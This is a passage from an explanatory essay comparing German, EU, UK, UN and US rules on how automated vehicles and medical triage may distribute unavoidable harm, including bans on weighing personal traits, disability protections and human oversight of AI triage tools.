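The argument requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure", which is a demanding condition. In an invented example, everyone has a yearly risk of 10 in ten million of dying in an unavoidable accident if cars always stay on course. If cars steer towards the smaller group, the risk falls to 4 for people who usually walk in company but rises to 12 for those who usually walk alone. With equal numbers of each, the average falls from 10 to 8, but the condition fails because the people who walk alone are worse off. They are in the same position as the southerners on Taurek's island.

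Even where everyone's risk falls, the argument may also justify Harris's survival lottery, which picks its victims at random and can lower everyone's prior risk. The commission would surely have rejected the lottery, since it refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and classed any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. So ignorance of who will die can't be the whole justification. The commission would need another distinction, such as Foot's between injuring people and failing to help them, to explain why the programming is acceptable and the lottery is not.

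The members did not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many will survive. A car whose brakes have failed as it approaches five pedestrians is close to this case. Requiring the fewest deaths seemed reasonable to the members, but they recommended further study.

The commission's rules also leave a conflict between the people inside and outside the car. In one example, a car on a hillside road can avoid hitting children playing ahead only by driving over the cliff. The commission thought nobody should require the driver to die for others. But under another of its rules, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. If the children count as uninvolved, the two principles leave the programmer without an answer.

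The rule on property is more practical, a proxy the commission knowingly chose because nobody could yet compute the real goal. The commission acknowledged that damaging property can also hurt people, for example if a road tanker spills oil or a city loses its electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases.

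This guidance rests on a difference between a driver, who reacts in an emergency, and a programmer, who writes the software months earlier and can hardly claim to have acted under the same pressure. The commission noted that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver was not to blame. It doubted that such a judgement, made afterwards about one person's situation, could become a general rule for a machine.

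### From guidance to binding rules

Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted a plan to implement the commission's results. In 2021, parliament added rules for driverless vehicles to the road traffic act. Section 1e of the current text, the German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable, and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one or another.

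Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for uninvolved people. The section also has no rule about numbers of victims. A manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce harm favours hitting one person over five. A lawyer for that one person could reply that the act must be read in light of the constitution and the 2006 ruling, and the section does not settle which is right.

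It is more precise about human review. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic law, it must stop safely and may propose a manoeuvre to a remote supervisor, who can approve it. If the supervisor prescribes a manoeuvre, the car must check it and not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. A remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus, as in Austin, would therefore not justify a manoeuvre in Germany if the car could detect the danger itself. The car's keeper must also store data on near misses, which injury statistics leave out, and give the data to the licensing authority on request if the authority needs them for its work.

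The European Union adopted similar wording in its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles. In an unavoidable choice between lives, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Manufacturers also must not put the lives of people inside the car above those of people outside it. This would rule out the passenger-protecting cars that many people in the 2016 surveys preferred for themselves, but it doesn't require cars to sacrifice their passengers.

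Regulators get little help enforcing the ban on weighting. The European Commission's guide to interpreting the regulation, edited by Ciuffo, Donà and colleagues, contains no guidance under the heading that includes the ban. It gives much more space to a footnote that suggests, purely as an example, a limit of one death per ten million hours of driving. At an average of 30 km/h, that is one death per 300 million km. Waymo's entire record of 270 million miles, about 435 million km, would be too short to test such a rate reliably. The limit also covers only total deaths, so a fleet could meet it while shifting risk from passengers to cyclists. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) amended the regulation's rules for checking compliance, including how a manufacturer's safety management extends to its suppliers.

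Some of the EU requirements also depend on the car detecting what has happened. After an accident, a car must aim to stop and then reach a safe standstill in the safest possible place. Software could follow this wording and still drag a pedestrian, as the Cruise car did, although that would probably conflict with the wider duty to minimise risk.

### Fair shares of risk

An expert group advising the European Commission took a different approach in 2020. Its chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, had co-written the 2016 study of the social dilemma. The group made 20 recommendations on safety, privacy, responsibility and other matters. It doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash, and recommended managing dilemmas through the way the car distributes risk during all its driving. If that distribution improves safety and reduces inequalities between groups of road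 users, the car's behaviour in a crash can be acceptable because it follows from the same policy.

The recommendation matches how planners work and treats a cyclist's vulnerability as a reason for more protection. But it does not specify the weights, so developers could claim to follow it with planners that divide risk quite differently.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also starts from overall risk. It requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, published on 17 June. They were still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the date given in the law firm CMS's article *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

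The sixth draft principle is the closest to a rule on how risk should be distributed. A car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and everyone else, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose that self-driving cars would cut yearly deaths among car occupants from 100 to 40 and raise deaths among cyclists from 10 to 12. The total would fall from 110 to 52, which would satisfy the act's requirement of safer roads overall. The draft does not define what an increase in risk must be proportionate to, so it is unclear whether this outcome would satisfy the sixth principle. In the same document, the government writes that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would rule out the two extra cyclist deaths. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles, which is also a weaker requirement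 than making every car comply with them.

The government rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to produce statistically reliable crash rates, and those rates would be available only after the decision to authorise a car. Instead, the government chose to describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards. Behaviour is also a proxy for safety, but it has an advantage in cases like the school buses, because passing one illegally counts as a failure even if nobody is hurt. Some respondents wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving. The government replied that nobody had defined one and that exceeding the international standard could delay the cars' benefits.

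A United Nations vehicle forum adopted that international standard, the first global rules for fully automated driving, on 24 June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the rules would probably come into force in January 2027. Countries in one treaty will accept each other's approvals under UN Regulation No. 185. The United States and China voted for a matching text under a second treaty, which does not require mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country in the second treaty is expected to start the process of adopting the rules but may decline and explain why. On 15 October, officials held a first workshop on applying the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026).

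The draft quoted by the UK Government requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the drafts rely more on a company's safety management, written safety case and on-road monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits software that changes every few weeks, but it also means that a regulator concerned with how a planner divides harm among people has to look for that in the company's own safety case.

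| Text | Personal traits | Number of victims | Inside and outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Must not count | No offsetting, but programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No duty to die for others, but no sacrifice of uninvolved people |
| German road traffic act, 2021 | Must not count | Duty to reduce harm, no explicit rule on numbers | No explicit rule |
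| EU regulation, 2022 | Must not count | Duty to minimise risk, no explicit rule on numbers | People outside must not rank below those inside |
| UK draft principles, 2026 | No ban, but extra care around people most at risk | Minimise the potential for harm | No disproportionate increase in risk for any group |

### Disabled patients and the German triage law

Germany had no law on triage when the pandemic began, and hospitals relied on recommendations from medical associations. The associations advised doctors to consider the chance that treatment would succeed and to treat other illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor prognosis. Nine people complained to the German Federal Constitutional Court, whose *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021) summarises their case. They feared that doctors would count their impairments as other illnesses or frailty, which would lower their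 statistical chance of success and therefore their priority. They also wanted parliament to decide, because disabled people could influence a law in a way that they could not influence a medical guideline.

The court upheld the complaints of eight of them. It held that the constitution's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability obliged parliament to protect them, and that parliament had done nothing. It left the method largely to parliament. The court also accepted a patient's chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion. It did not think the principle against weighing one life against another prevented parliament from setting criteria, so in its view choosing whom to treat is different from shooting down a plane.

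Germany's parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* explains its main provisions. If an infectious disease contributed to a shortage, doctors could allocate intensive care only by patients' current, short-term probability of survival. They could not consider disability, age or frailty as such. Two doctors with experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. Doctors could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

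Under these limits, a German hospital could not have ranked patients by life-years, or taken ventilators away from patients as New York's rule allows. It also could not have followed the two Dutch teams that gave a man with Down syndrome lower priority because they expected him to need the ventilator for longer.

Disability campaigners still objected to the law, because a doctor who is prejudiced about disabled people's prospects can underestimate their chance of survival. The evidence on SOFA and chronic kidney disease supports part of this concern, and a second opinion does little to prevent an error that both doctors share. Some campaigners would have preferred a lottery. That is harder to justify when two patients really do have very different chances of survival, because more people would die if doctors chose at random.

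Intensive-care doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the law on other grounds, arguing that it interfered with their conscience and professional judgement. The ban on reallocation particularly troubled them because it required them to leave a ventilator with its current patient even if a new arrival had a much better chance of survival. In practice, the person who fell ill first would have priority, whatever criterion was used to choose between new patients.

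The German Ethics Council, an official advisory body, had defended the opposite position in March 2020. It considered ending treatment that one patient still needs in order to save another unlawful, though it thought a doctor who did so in good conscience could hope for leniency. This resembles the driving commission's view of the driver in an emergency, and it means doctors find out only after acting whether a court will excuse them.

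The constitutional court declared section 5c void on 23 September 2025 and published the decision on 4 November. Two of the eight judges dissented. The majority found that the section restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Federal power over infectious diseases covers fighting them, but a triage rule deals with their consequences. The judges did not decide whether short-term survival is the right criterion or whether doctors may reallocate a ventilator, so the doctors won their case without a ruling on their main moral complaint.

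The ruling applies retroactively, but the 2021 duty to protect disabled patients still stands. The court indicated that the 16 states could each pass a triage law. If they did so separately, two hospitals a few kilometres apart could apply different rules to the same patient. The federal parliament might also require protection against discrimination in the contracts between doctors and patients, although it said in 2022 that it did not want to do this. If a large outbreak came before any new law was passed, doctors would have to rely mainly on guidelines from their own associations, as they did when the disabled complainants went to court to change this.

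### American civil-rights rules

In the United States, civil-rights officials acted on triage before any state had to use its triage rules. Alabama's ventilator criteria from 2010 stated that people with severe intellectual disability or advanced dementia "may be poor candidates" for a ventilator. Disability organisations complained to the civil-rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services in March 2020. On 8 April the office announced that Alabama had agreed to remove the criteria from its websites and not to adopt similar criteria or strict age limits in future. The state had already written new guidelines in February and denied that the 2010 criteria still applied, so the agreement mainly removed a document that a hospital might have followed by mistake.

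Later agreements addressed the scoring in more detail. Utah, for example, agreed in August 2020 to stop using long-term life expectancy and to let doctors correct a SOFA-based score for patients whose disability would distort it. The agreement kept survival as the goal of triage.

In 2024 the department turned some of these principles into general rules. One bars health-care providers that receive federal money from denying someone treatment based on a measure that places a lower value on extending their life because of a disability. This rule prohibits the use of QALYs that Harris objected to, but still allows a doctor to conclude that a treatment will not work.

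The second rule covers decision-support tools, from machine learning to scores that a nurse adds up on paper. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Searching by input can miss bias that comes from what a tool predicts. The care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, and its bias came from predicting cost. It did use age and sex, so a hospital's search should have identified it, but a review of only those inputs could still have missed the effect on Black patients. The rule also bans discrimination through such tools in general, which should cover a bad target variable if someone finds it.

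### The EU AI Act and the World Health Organization

The EU's AI Act classifies software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Developers must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The act also mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

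The experiments on automation bias suggest that warning reviewers about over-reliance will not be enough, but the act sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate. It generally does not cover calculations that follow rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not cover New York's SOFA bands, though it would cover a more accurate machine-learning model. Self-driving cars mostly fall under vehicle law, and the act's oversight duties do not apply to them directly.

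The World Health Organization's guidance is broader and not binding. Its 2021 report on AI for health recommends that people remain in control of medical decisions and that designers promote fairness and explain their systems. Its 2020 paper on allocating scarce resources lists principles that might apply: equality, the best outcomes, priority for the worst off, and priority for people who help others. The paper suggests that different principles could suit different resources. This is reasonable, but a doctor with one ventilator would still have to choose which principle to apply.

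### Where the rules conflict

Bans on using personal traits are hard to apply when a trait affects the predicted risk of death. Suppose an impact would kill a 30-year-old pedestrian 10% of the time and an 80-year-old 30% of the time. A car that minimises expected deaths would steer towards the younger person. Age would decide whom it hit, even though both lives counted equally. The German and EU driving rules do not make clear whether this counts as weighing by personal characteristics. Geisslinger's planner avoids the question by leaving age out of its harm estimate.

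German triage law treated a similar problem differently. Section 5c barred doctors from considering a disability in itself but let them consider the patient's short-term chance of survival, even if the disability affected it. American officials also accept individual medical judgements of survival. If driving followed the same approach, a car could use age to predict injury but not to value lives. The strongest objection is that estimating a stranger's age from a camera image is much less reliable than a doctor's examination.

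Extra caution around children creates another apparent conflict. The UK draft principles call for it, and the EU regulation requires cars to consider vulnerability, yet a child's age is a personal characteristic. Slowing down near a school harms nobody, so one can distinguish caution in advance from choosing a victim in an unavoidable crash. A planner that uses one continuous score for both does not distinguish them unless an engineer makes it do so.

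The medical texts also differ on age. American settlements restricted its use, section 5c excluded it, and the Dutch guideline uses it to break ties. Herington's team found that favouring younger patients saved the most lives, including more Black and Hispanic patients. A ban on using age protects older patients from being turned away for their age, but on that evidence it leads to more deaths, some of them among Black and Hispanic patients, whom civil-rights law also protects.

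### Whether guidance has changed any system

Guidance has clearly changed other documents. The German commission's ban on weighing personal traits reappears in German and EU law, and Alabama withdrew its triage criteria. Evidence that these changes affected any patient or pedestrian is much harder to find. American hospitals hardly ever used their ventilator rules. The ban on weighing personal traits may have had some effect on cars, but the usual cost terms in planners did not count people anyway. The planners that engineers have built on the EU recommendations are research software, and companies do not publish the weights used in their own planners.

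The best evidence of a legal rule changing a driving system comes from American school bus laws. Cameras on the buses recorded Waymo's violations, and the company changed its software within months, though violations continued. Nothing similar detects violations of a rule against weighing lives, but regulators could test for them by running a planner through pairs of simulated emergencies that differ only in a pedestrian's apparent age or disability, and comparing whom it puts at risk. The test would also reveal unintended bias.
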